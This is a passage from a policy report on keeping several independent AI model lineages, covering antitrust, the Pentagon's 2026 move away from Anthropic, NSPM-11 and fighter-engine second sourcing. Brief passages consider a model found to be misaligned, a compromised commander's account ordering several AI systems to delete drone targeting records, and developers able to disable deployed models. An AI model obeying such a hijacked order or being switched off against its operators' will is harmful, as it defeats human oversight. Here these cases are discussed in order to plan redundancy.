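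Even a voluntary pause could be profitable, because the leaders would save the cost of their next models while subscribers kept paying for the current ones. This is roughly the harm to customers described in the September lawsuit. Regular meetings about development schedules would also give rivals a chance to discuss prices, customers or hiring. However, any of the companies could slow down alone today without needing antitrust advice, which the newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported as one of the main criticisms of the August statement. The usual reply is that the companies want an agreement because a developer that stops alone loses customers and influence to less careful rivals.

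A slowdown might help diversity, though neither side emphasised this. If the leading developers paused, second-rank model lineages would have time to become capable enough to oversee the leading ones. This benefit could disappear if developers had to reveal their training methods to each other to prove compliance, because they might then converge on the same methods. Giving that information to a government inspector instead would reduce the risk.

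Congress could write a much narrower exemption than the one the companies reportedly sought. The law could list the permitted acts, expire after a year or two, let any developer join, require a government official at every meeting, and keep agreements on prices or customers illegal. Ferguson's objection would be weaker against such a law if the accompanying safety rules did not shut out smaller developers. A broad exemption would require the public to trust companies whose commercial interest in delay is hard to separate from their interest in safety.

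### What antitrust can do for diversity

Antitrust can preserve separate developers and sometimes their separate base models. In the earlier example, four vendors each have a quarter of the market and an independent lineage. If two merge, the HHI rises from 2,500 to 3,750, but the effective number of lineages stays at 4 as long as the merged company keeps both base models in use. If it retires one and moves the customers to the other, as buyers often do to save money, the number falls to about 2.7. Blocking the merger prevents that loss, but if all four vendors had built on the same base model, the merger would not have reduced the number of lineages.

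Antitrust can also keep distribution channels open. In September 2025 a federal judge who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred it from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its AI app Gemini. Google appealed. Such an order helps other developers' models reach people who might otherwise never see them, and making Nvidia's pledge binding would do the same for open-weight models.

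Other antitrust remedies could work against diversity of models even if economists had good reason to call them successful. If a court split a dominant AI developer in two, both successors would presumably start with copies of the same weights. If the developer had 60% of the market and the successors divided it equally, their combined contribution to the HHI would drop from 3,600 to 1,800, but the effective number of lineages would not change until they had trained new base models. If a court instead forced the developer to license its model to competitors, customers would have more sellers but might end up with fewer lineages, because some of those competitors would stop training their own models.

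A strict merger policy could also mean fewer start-ups, because investors in new developers often expect to make their money by selling the company to a larger one. In *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, Jamison (2026) rejects the common belief that large firms stifle innovation and thinks that aggressive intervention would slow AI down. Even if Jamison is right about the pace, faster progress by a few firms would not make their models fail independently.

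Antitrust authorities cannot order rivals to use different data, teacher models or training methods, and they cannot create a developer that investors will not fund. A developer that stays independent because regulators blocked its sale still needs customers, and governments are among the few buyers large enough to deliberately keep a second supplier in business.

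## Government purchasing: the Pentagon's move from one AI model to several

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but its classified systems relied on one model, Anthropic's Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon then spent more than six months replacing it, and the White House told national security agencies to bring in models from several vendors.

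### Four contracts and one model

A model needs security approval before it can run on a classified network, and Anthropic got that approval early. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Claude reached the military mainly through other contractors' platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for commanders.

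In July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts covering four model lineages, but the effective number in use on its classified networks was about one. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, who called it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute. Michael worried that the model might fall behind its competitors, not that it might have a hidden flaw. Keeping a second model running is the remedy for both problems, because without one a buyer can't leave a bad model quickly.

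### The dispute over two uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

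The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should decide how soldiers use their tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and he feared the company might disable its software. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

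Anthropic replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His reliability argument is one any manufacturer might make about a product's limits, and it is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. On surveillance, Anthropic was mostly objecting to what the law allows, and that objection is harder to distinguish from the veto Hegseth complained about.

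On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

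Hegseth had also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This was the most dangerous step for diversity because Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors, supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Applied literally, the ban could have left Anthropic unable to train new models, ending a line of models that many people outside government use.

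### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The first covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin also found that the law did not allow Hegseth's ban on other companies dealing with Anthropic, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor.

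The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. The statute covers attempts to sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the ruling depended heavily on what "manipulate" means. The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the surrounding verbs suggested deliberate, deceptive subversion.

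The two courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each replacement before use. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both points are true and apply to every other developer that trains models for the military. Excluding one developer therefore leaves a buyer equally exposed to the others, but it can protect itself against an unwelcome new version by testing it and having another supplier ready.

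CCIA, a computer industry trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for commercial firms that want to work with national security agencies. If CCIA is right, some potential suppliers will stay away. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's court case database (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

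### How long the switch took

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the beginning of September. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago". These are the Pentagon's own figures, and it had an interest in showing that it could manage without Anthropic.

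Anthropic's models remained in use elsewhere in government. The Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the government allowed agencies to keep using Claude after Lin temporarily blocked some of the measures in March. In April the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. This suggests that some agencies considered Anthropic's models hard to replace for certain work, even with several alternatives available.

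Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less satisfied, saying that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison is better evidence about the Pentagon's software than about the replacement models.

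Six months is a tolerable delay in a contract dispute, but it would be far too long if the only model on the classified networks were found to be misaligned. The Pentagon would have to keep using a model it distrusted or stop the work that depended on it. Civilian agencies acted faster but were not much better prepared. Three days after Trump's order, the health department told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, it would have done this before it needed the alternatives.

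### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while the migration was under way. It replaced Biden's directive on the same subject and names no company. In its first section, Trump blamed previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", which is only partly fair. Agencies started using Claude under Biden, but the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov and signed its $200 million agreement with Anthropic after Trump returned to office.

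The instruction most relevant to diversity, in Section 4(a), gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly take on "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The stated aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Two vendors would satisfy the wording. An agency could also comply by making it easier to add models, even if it used only one. Under Section 2(b), agencies should draw on "diverse suppliers", large and small, and may adapt open-source models, but the section does not mention base models or how many an agency should have.

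Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement addresses a real danger, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. It also favours models that agencies run on their own machines, including open-weight ones. But a developer that found a serious flaw would need the government's consent before changing a deployed model, so the government would need its own means of spotting the flaw and another model to use in the meantime.

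It is less clear whether a contract that forbids certain uses counts as a capability to "prevent use". Anthropic's restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. Training a model to refuse certain requests comes closer to preventing use, but every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a broad reading of the clause would cover the entire industry.

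Section 3(b) requires agencies, to the extent the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. Agencies may end a contract "for default", meaning the supplier is at fault, or "for convenience", which implies no fault. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The section does not specify how many departures from the policies make a pattern or whether an agency may renew an exception.

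In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz emphasise different points. Nguyen, who led AI adoption at the National Security Agency, sees using several rival developers as a hedge against any one of them becoming a choke point. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits if it loses the talent and technology of a leading developer.

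### More suppliers on the same terms

The memorandum therefore encourages agencies to add suppliers but requires them to drop those that persistently reject its conditions. Diversity on the classified networks probably still increased overall. If OpenAI, Google and xAI each took a third of the work that Claude had done, the effective number of lineages would rise from 1 to 3. If the Pentagon had added all three and kept Claude with an equal share, the number would have been 4. The Pentagon probably would not have added them so quickly without the dispute, because it had held agreements with all three since the previous summer and still relied on Claude alone.

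OpenAI and Google train separate base models, and accepting the same usage policy in a Pentagon contract does not change the models' weights. Post-training is more likely to make the models similar. A customer that dislikes refusals will ask each supplier for a version that refuses less, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers a reason to agree. Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same designation.

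Models from different developers could share a weakness if all the developers train them to treat any apparently authorised order as final. Suppose an intruder takes over a commander's account and orders several AI systems to delete records of a drone's targets. A human may notice in time if one of the models flags the order, but models that all treat it as final will fail together, even if they have nothing else in common.

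The Pentagon can reasonably answer that unpredictable refusals during an operation can also get people killed, and that the military already has lawyers and commanders whose job is to stop unlawful orders. Its suppliers may also have kept some limits. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly included a "safety layer", although Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a message to employees. The risk to diversity depends on whether agencies only demand control over how models may be used or also push every supplier to train the same kind of obedience into its models.

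The exceptions in section 3(b) offer a partial solution. An agency could keep an excluded developer's model for testing and use it to look for flaws in the approved ones. Its limits on weapons and surveillance would hardly matter for that work. But a one-year exception is a weak basis for hiring staff and obtaining security approval, so agencies could depend on this arrangement more if the exception were renewable.

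### Other purchasing rules

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, had proposed a different approach before the dispute. Their Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, first introduced in December 2024, would require the Pentagon to award contracts competitively when it buys cloud computing, data infrastructure or general-purpose AI models from companies with at least $50 million a year in defence contracts. The Pentagon would also have to protect its rights over its own data, favour arrangements that use several clouds, and report to Congress on competition and concentration in the AI market.

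The bill would help smaller suppliers compete, and the reports could reveal a dependence before it became a crisis. But the bill probably would not have prevented this crisis, because four developers had won agreements in 2025 and the Pentagon still used only one of their models on classified networks. Using several clouds doesn't solve the problem either, because a single model can run on all of them.

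Civilian agencies already have guidance against vendor lock-in. In April 2025, the White House budget office told them in memorandum M-25-22 to write contracts that let them move their data and models elsewhere, provide for the transfer of knowledge to their own staff, and make licences and prices clear. These terms make it easier to leave a supplier. But the guidance does not apply to national security systems, where the Pentagon's dependence arose, and an agency can follow it while using a single model for everything.

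The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, took a different approach with a draft contract clause in March 2026. The draft would give agencies a licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose and limit them to American systems. It would also make a contractor responsible for the conduct of the companies whose AI it supplies. The clause would bring a term much like the one Anthropic had refused into civilian purchasing, so many more suppliers would have to accept such a term to win government contracts.

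People disagree about how the draft would affect open-source models. Critics point out that a firm selling a product built on open weights may have no contract with the model's developer, and so no way to make the developer accept the government's terms. Small contractors might then avoid open models or buy from a large developer that will sign. But an agency that holds the weights can keep using them regardless of what their developer wants, which is much of what the clause is meant to secure. GSA could resolve the contract problem by exempting developers who only publish weights and holding the contractor responsible for its own version. The limit to American systems would still exclude Chinese base models and perhaps products derived from them, which may be sensible for security but leaves fewer model lineages to choose from.

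Congress was still working on the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy, in early December 2026, so none of these proposals had become law through it. Nguyen wants Congress to put NSPM-11's main elements into defence and intelligence legislation. Otherwise a later president can revoke the memorandum as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. If Congress takes up Nguyen's proposal, it could also define "multiple vendors" more carefully.

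### What a multi-vendor rule must specify

The first requirement is that developers other than the leading one get a share of the work. Suppose an agency has contracts with five developers, each with its own base model, but one does 90% of the work and the others do 2.5% each. The effective number of lineages is 1 / (0.9² + 4 × 0.025²), or about 1.2, compared with 1.7 for two developers that split the work 70 to 30. A rule could therefore reserve a minimum share of use for lineages other than the leading one. It could measure use by completed tasks, because spending would overstate the share of an expensive model.

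This would sometimes mean using the second-best model. Michael argues for having several models because the leader changes from month to month, which justifies being able to switch but not paying for a model that is behind today. An agency could limit the loss by giving the second model routine work and having it check the leader's output. Government work alone will not keep a frontier developer in business, since an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years is small compared with what such a company spends on computing. It mainly keeps the second supplier's model approved, installed and familiar to the people who would need it.

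A rule also has to require agencies to show through testing that they can switch models. Agencies could turn off the main model for a day, without warning the staff who rely on it, and run an important task on the second one. They would record how long the switch took, what stopped working and how many more errors people found. To pass, agencies would need their own copies of the instructions, records and test questions they use with the main model, and the second model would need security approval in advance. NSPM-11 already orders standard methods for testing AI systems, which officials could extend to cover switching.

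For purchasing to preserve diversity, the suppliers must also use different base models. The Pentagon's four original developers train their own, but as agencies follow the instruction to buy from small companies, more suppliers may share a base model, because many small companies adapt another developer's open-weight model. Bidders should have to name their base model and any teacher model used for distillation. Agencies would also need some technical proof of a model's origin, because a supplier may be mistaken or dishonest.

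Finally, the government should not rely on a single integrator for access to all of its models. An integrator is a contractor that builds other companies' products into one system, as Palantir does with Maven. Using an integrator can make it easier to switch models, which may be why the Maven work moved first. But if every model receives its information and instructions through Palantir's software, an error in that software can cause all of them to make mistakes at once, and the government is locked in to the integrator instead of the developer. The government could own the connections between the platform and the models, and keep at least one model available without going through the integrator.

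An agency would pay for the second route, the drills and the reserved share of work every year, even in the many years when its main model works well. The Pentagon has faced the same choice with weapons, and it has sometimes paid for a second supplier and sometimes decided that one was enough.

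## Lessons from defence: the fighter engine competition and the mergers of the 1990s

In 1984 the US Air Force began splitting its orders for fighter engines between two companies with separate designs, after a decade of depending on one. In the 1990s the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge. In 2011 it cancelled a similar two-supplier arrangement for a newer fighter, the F-35, because it thought a second engine cost too much. Many audits of these decisions show what a second supplier costs and what the buyer gets for the money.

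### Why the Air Force wanted a second engine

Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine entered service in 1974 and powered both the twin-engine F-15 and the single-engine F-16. Its thrust was eight times its weight, double the ratio of earlier fighter engines, but it had two serious faults. In some conditions the airflow inside it broke down and the pilot had to restart it in mid-air, which was much more dangerous in the F-16. It also wore out quickly, partly because pilots used the extra power for new manoeuvres that worked the throttle harder than the designers had expected.

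Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a RAND case study, describes the dispute that followed. Pratt pointed out that the engine met its specification and that the company had warned the Air Force about maintenance costs. It would fix the faults if the Air Force paid the full cost. The Air Force had no other supplier, and in 1979 strikes at Pratt's subcontractors threatened to delay new aircraft as well.

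General Electric (GE) had lost the contests to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975 it used its own money to build a demonstrator, based largely on its engine for the B-1 bomber, and in 1979 the Air Force gave it $79.7 million to develop the design further. In 1980 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, warned in *Is The Joint Air Force/Navy Alternate Engine Program Workable?* that the programme, as then organised, might not deliver a usable engine in time or be worth its cost. But the engine worked and became the F110. Pratt & Whitney responded by redesigning the parts of its F100 that caused the trouble. The Pentagon spent over $376 million developing GE's engine and another $600 million improving Pratt's, according to *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* (Bolkcom, 2009).

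### How the yearly split worked

In 1983 the Air Force asked both companies for prices on about 2,000 engines over six years. Each had to quote for the whole order and for shares of 75%, 50% and 25%. The Air Force could then change the split every year, so neither company could count on the next order. Both also had to offer warranties to repair any defect for three years or 1,000 flying hours, and to cover the hottest parts for eight years or 3,000 "tactical cycles" (roughly, swings of the throttle from low power to high and back).

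The prospect of a rival had already changed Pratt's position. In December 1982, before the formal contest opened, the company offered almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price, with guarantees it had refused to give in 1977 and 1978. The Air Force turned the offer down because it expected to do better by going ahead with the contest.

Pratt then priced its bid to discourage a split. If the Air Force bought even one engine fewer than the whole order from Pratt, Pratt's warranty would cost about three times what officials expected the covered work to cost. GE's warranty became cheaper as its share fell. In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE for F-16s and 40 from Pratt for F-15s. Pratt had another 120 on order under an earlier contract, so it still supplied more than half of that year's engines.

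GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the order between the two companies cost more than giving it all to either one would have, but that the decision was still reasonable. The Air Force expected savings in later rounds, more responsive suppliers, more factory capacity for a war, and protection if one production line stopped.

Pratt recovered, and for fiscal 1990 it won the larger share for the third year running, with 138 engines to GE's 93, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*. From 1985 to 1990 the two companies' totals were almost even, at 51% and 49%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. The threat of losing orders worked because the company that won the smaller share one year stayed in production and could win the larger share the next.

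### What the competition achieved

Estimates of the savings depend on what analysts compare the prices with. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2007), GAO testimony to Congress, cited Air Force figures showing that over the first four years the engines cost nearly 30% less to buy than the programme's baseline estimate, and about 16% less to operate and support. That baseline was a forecast and may have been too high, in which case the figures overstate the savings.

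In *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012) used a stricter comparison. They projected the pre-competition price trend forward, adjusted it for the new parts in Pratt's engine, and measured how far actual prices fell below it. They found savings of 11% to 18% of the purchase cost for this contest and one other. Pratt maintained that there was no evidence of any saving.

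The evidence on reliability is stronger. According to Air Force data in Nash's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*, the minimum interval between overhauls of an engine's hottest section rose from 1,800 to 4,000 cycles. Pilots could also move the throttle freely again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009) describes greater reliability, not lower cost, as the competition's main goal.

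The Air Force might have achieved some of this improvement without a competitor by paying Pratt to fix the F100. Both companies solved the problems mostly with existing technology, so the obstacle had been the argument over who should pay. People who worked on the engines told Camm that the warranties had not changed the designs. But the competition clearly strengthened the Air Force's bargaining position, because if one company refused a request, the Air Force could now order from the other.

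### Methods of second sourcing

A buyer can get a second supplier without getting a second design, most simply through licensed production, in which another company builds the same product from the original designer's drawings. In the 1980s the Navy hired Pratt to build GE's F404 engine for the F/A-18 fighter this way, and the two companies competed on price from 1986 to 1989. Officials told the GAO that GE became somewhat more responsive, but that this was a poor form of competition because nobody was trying to improve the design.

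Drawings leave out much of what a workforce has learned, so buyers have also used leader-follower contracts, in which the experienced company teaches the newcomer. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government can pay the leader to subcontract part of the order to the follower and help it, give each company its own contract, or have the follower hire the leader for assistance. However, the leader has to train its own competitor. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023), a George Mason University study of second sourcing, recommends moving away from the method and notes that past attempts have failed because know-how was difficult to transfer. A guide from the Defense Systems Management College also lists teaming, in which companies develop a product jointly and then compete to make it, but this also produces a single design.

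For the fighter engines, the Air Force used a more expensive method. It set a shared requirement for both companies and let each meet it with its own design. This is the only one of these methods that protects against a design flaw. If a licensee had built half of the F100s, a strike at Pratt's suppliers would have done less damage, but every engine would still have been prone to the same stalls.

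AI has equivalents of all these arrangements. Two cloud companies that run the same model resemble licensed producers, because customers can switch if one has an outage but will find the same flaws at the other. Distillation is closer to leader-follower production, since one developer's model is trained on the outputs of another's. Two base models trained on different data, with no common teacher model, are the equivalent of the F100 and F110. NSPM-11's phrase "multiple vendors" would cover any of these three arrangements.

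### The cost of splitting an order

Splitting an order costs money because factories get better with practice. Analysts describe this with a learning curve, on which each doubling of the total number built multiplies the cost of a unit by the same fraction, r. If the first unit costs C, then

cost of unit n = C × n^(log₂ r)

On a 90% learning curve, unit cost falls by 10% with each doubling of cumulative output. A supplier that gets half the order misses one doubling, so its unit cost is about 11% higher than if it had filled the whole order (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Competition then has to cut the price by 10% to match what a single supplier would have reached, and only a larger cut saves money. On a steeper 80% curve, unit cost is 25% higher and the price has to fall by 20% to break even.

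A second source that joins late has a further disadvantage. Johnstone (2022) gives an example on an 80% learning curve in which the first factory has built 150 units and cut the labour per unit from 20,000 hours to 3,986. The newcomer starts with 80% of that improvement, so its first unit would take about 7,200 hours, roughly what the original factory needed for its 24th.

The savings of 11% to 18% that Woolsey and colleagues measured would narrowly pass the test on a 90% learning curve. But the test counts only production costs. A second design also needs its own development programme and decades of spare parts and engineering support, and these costs dominated the argument over the F-35.

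### The F-35's second engine

Congress told the Pentagon in 1996 to provide for engine competition in the programme that became the F-35. Pratt developed the main engine, the F135, while GE and Rolls-Royce developed an interchangeable alternative, the F136. The case for a second engine as insurance was stronger than in 1984, because the Pentagon expected the F-35 to make up most of its fighter force. Pratt had also derived the F135 from its engine for the F-22, another new fighter. Sullivan warned that almost the whole fleet could come to depend on similar engine cores from one company.

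The two F-35 engines would not have been completely independent either. Pratt designed some parts for both, including the exhaust nozzles and the lift fan that lets the Marine Corps version land vertically. A fault in one of those parts could have affected every aircraft with that part, whichever engine it had.

The Pentagon first proposed dropping the F136 in its budget for 2007. Congress refused and ordered three studies, which reached different conclusions from the same data.

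| Study (2007) | Extra cost of a second engine | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, presented by Sullivan | $3.6–4.5 billion | 10.3–12.3% of purchase and support costs |
| IDA, summarised by Woolsey and colleagues | $8.8 billion | 40% of purchase costs alone, or 18% of purchase and support costs |
| Pentagon cost analysts, reported by Bolkcom | not reported | 25.6% of purchase and support costs |

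Much of the gap comes from the cost of keeping the engines running. The GAO added nothing for this because it assumed that the number of aircraft and the cost per flying hour would be the same with one type of engine or two. Woolsey and colleagues added $4.6 billion because two designs need separate software support and improvement programmes, and engines built in smaller numbers cost more to repair. Their accounting looks more realistic. They called a 40% saving on purchases implausible, and had no past data to show whether the Pentagon could save 18% by also making the companies compete for support work.

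Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what the insurance would have cost. The second engine required $5.1 billion in present-value terms, and a 40% saving on purchases would have repaid all of it. Savings of 11% to 18% would have repaid between a quarter and a half, leaving the Pentagon to justify about $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion by other benefits, above all a lower risk of having to ground every F-35 at once.

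Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not think these benefits justified the expense. He told Congress in 2010 that "almost none of the customers will buy two engines". The Navy and Marine Corps had little room on ships for two sets of spares, and he expected European buyers to prefer the engine with European parts. Only the Air Force's orders would then have been open to competition. Officials added that paying for a second engine would mean buying 50 to 80 fewer aircraft over five years, and that engines had become much more reliable since the 1970s.

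Gates's point about customers weakens the price argument more than the safety argument. If the Navy used one engine and European air forces the other, the companies would rarely compete for the same order, but a flaw in one design would still ground only part of the allied fleet. The safety argument was hard to make, however, because nobody could say how likely such a flaw was. The GAO itself thought fleet-wide groundings unlikely with modern engines, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that there was no way to calculate the probability.

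Congress had provided about $2.5 billion by 2009, but it stopped the funding in 2011, and the Pentagon terminated the programme that April. GE and Rolls-Royce continued briefly with their own money and gave up in December. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) criticised how the Pentagon reached its decision. The Pentagon's full analysis in 2007 had slightly favoured one engine, and a partial update in 2009 had slightly favoured two. The Pentagon then relied on a projection that preparing the F136 for competition would cost $2.9 billion by 2016, without counting any later savings. GAO warned that the government would struggle to justify competition at all if near-term costs always came first.

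In July 2014 the Pentagon grounded every F-35 for nearly two weeks after one aircraft's engine caught fire. A competing engine would have made little difference then, because under the Pentagon's 2010 schedule few F-35s, if any, would have carried it by that point. The fleet that depends on the existing engine, the F135, is now much larger, so a similar grounding would do far more harm.

### The mergers after 1993

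While Congress was asking for a second engine, the Pentagon was reducing the number of companies that could compete for its work. At a dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives that shrinking post-Cold War budgets could not support all their companies. Norman Augustine, one of the executives, later named the dinner the "Last Supper". The same year, the Pentagon agreed to let merged companies charge some of their reorganisation costs to government contracts, reasoning that larger firms with fewer half-empty factories would be cheaper.

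The US government allowed Lockheed to merge with Martin Marietta in 1995 and Boeing to buy McDonnell Douglas in 1997, but it opposed Lockheed Martin's purchase of Northrop Grumman, which the companies agreed in July 1997. The Justice Department sued to block the deal in March 1998, with the Pentagon's support, because the two companies competed in military aircraft and in electronic equipment such as radar. They abandoned the deal that July.

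The Pentagon's 2022 report on competition among its suppliers found that the number of large aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to 5. The 51 had not all competed to build the same products. The report found that suppliers of tactical missiles had fallen from 13 to 3, of fixed-wing aircraft from 8 to 3, and of satellites from 8 to 4.

The mergers did not immediately reduce the number of designs in service. Boeing kept building McDonnell Douglas's F-15 and F/A-18. The effect came later, when the military wanted a new aircraft and fewer design teams could bid for it. A merger of AI developers would probably have a similarly delayed effect if the merged company kept selling both base models but trained only one successor. The delay would be much shorter, because developers replace their leading models within months, while a fighter stays in production for decades.

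The Pentagon also reduced variety through its purchasing. It chose the F-35 as a common design for three services partly to save money. RAND's *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* found no plausible conditions under which the F-35 would cost less over its life than three separate fighters. It attributed this to the services' differing needs, which made a common design expensive. RAND also found that joint programmes had historically coincided with a fall in the number of aircraft makers. Falling budgets probably explain part of that link, since they encourage both joint programmes and mergers.

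The effect of the mergers on prices is less clear than critics suggest. The economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan found that as markets became more concentrated, the Pentagon awarded more money without competition and used more contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs. But they found no significant increase in the cost of major weapons, which they attributed to the bargaining power the government had because it was often the only customer.

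The Pentagon's bargaining power could not create spare production capacity. According to figures cited by Letts and colleagues, 98% of suppliers in the second and third tiers of the munitions industry were the Pentagon's only source for what they made. Only Aerojet Rocketdyne, for example, could provide the motor for the Javelin anti-tank missile. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised demand, the United States struggled to increase production. Mergers were only one cause. Years of small, irregular orders also gave new suppliers little reason to enter the market.

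### How far the comparison with AI holds

The engine contest worked largely because the Air Force controlled the market. It could keep the losing company interested by giving it a quarter of one year's order, and foreign air forces tended to follow its choice. A government buys only a small part of what an AI developer sells, so it has much less influence over which developers survive. It also has less power than the Pentagon had with weapons makers to hold prices down if developers merge.

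AI models also have a different cost structure from fighter engines. Most of the money in the F-35 engine programme was for building and maintaining thousands of engines, so dividing the order gave each factory less practice. This learning-curve penalty barely applies to AI models, because copying a trained model costs almost nothing and the computing power needed to run it depends mainly on how much people use it. The main expense of a second lineage is development, which costs the same whether the model gets 5% of the work or half.

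Suppose a competitive base model costs $2 billion to develop and a government spends $400 million a year on AI. If a second supplier reduced the government's prices by 10%, the government would save $40 million a year and need 50 years to recover the development cost, long after the model was obsolete. A government therefore could not justify paying to develop a second frontier model on price alone. But while commercial customers support several developers, the government has to pay only to approve, install and test another model, which makes a second source much cheaper in AI than in fighter engines.

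Independence is harder to preserve in AI. An AI developer that trains on a competitor's outputs can unknowingly pick up some of the faults in the competitor's model, whereas Pratt could not have acquired the F110's design flaws by watching it run. The Air Force knew it was buying two designs because it had paid to develop both, but an agency that buys finished AI products has to find out where they came from. If the market stopped supporting more than one frontier developer, a government that wanted another independent line of models would have to pay to develop it, as the US government did with GE's engine.

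## A public model: Switzerland's Apertus

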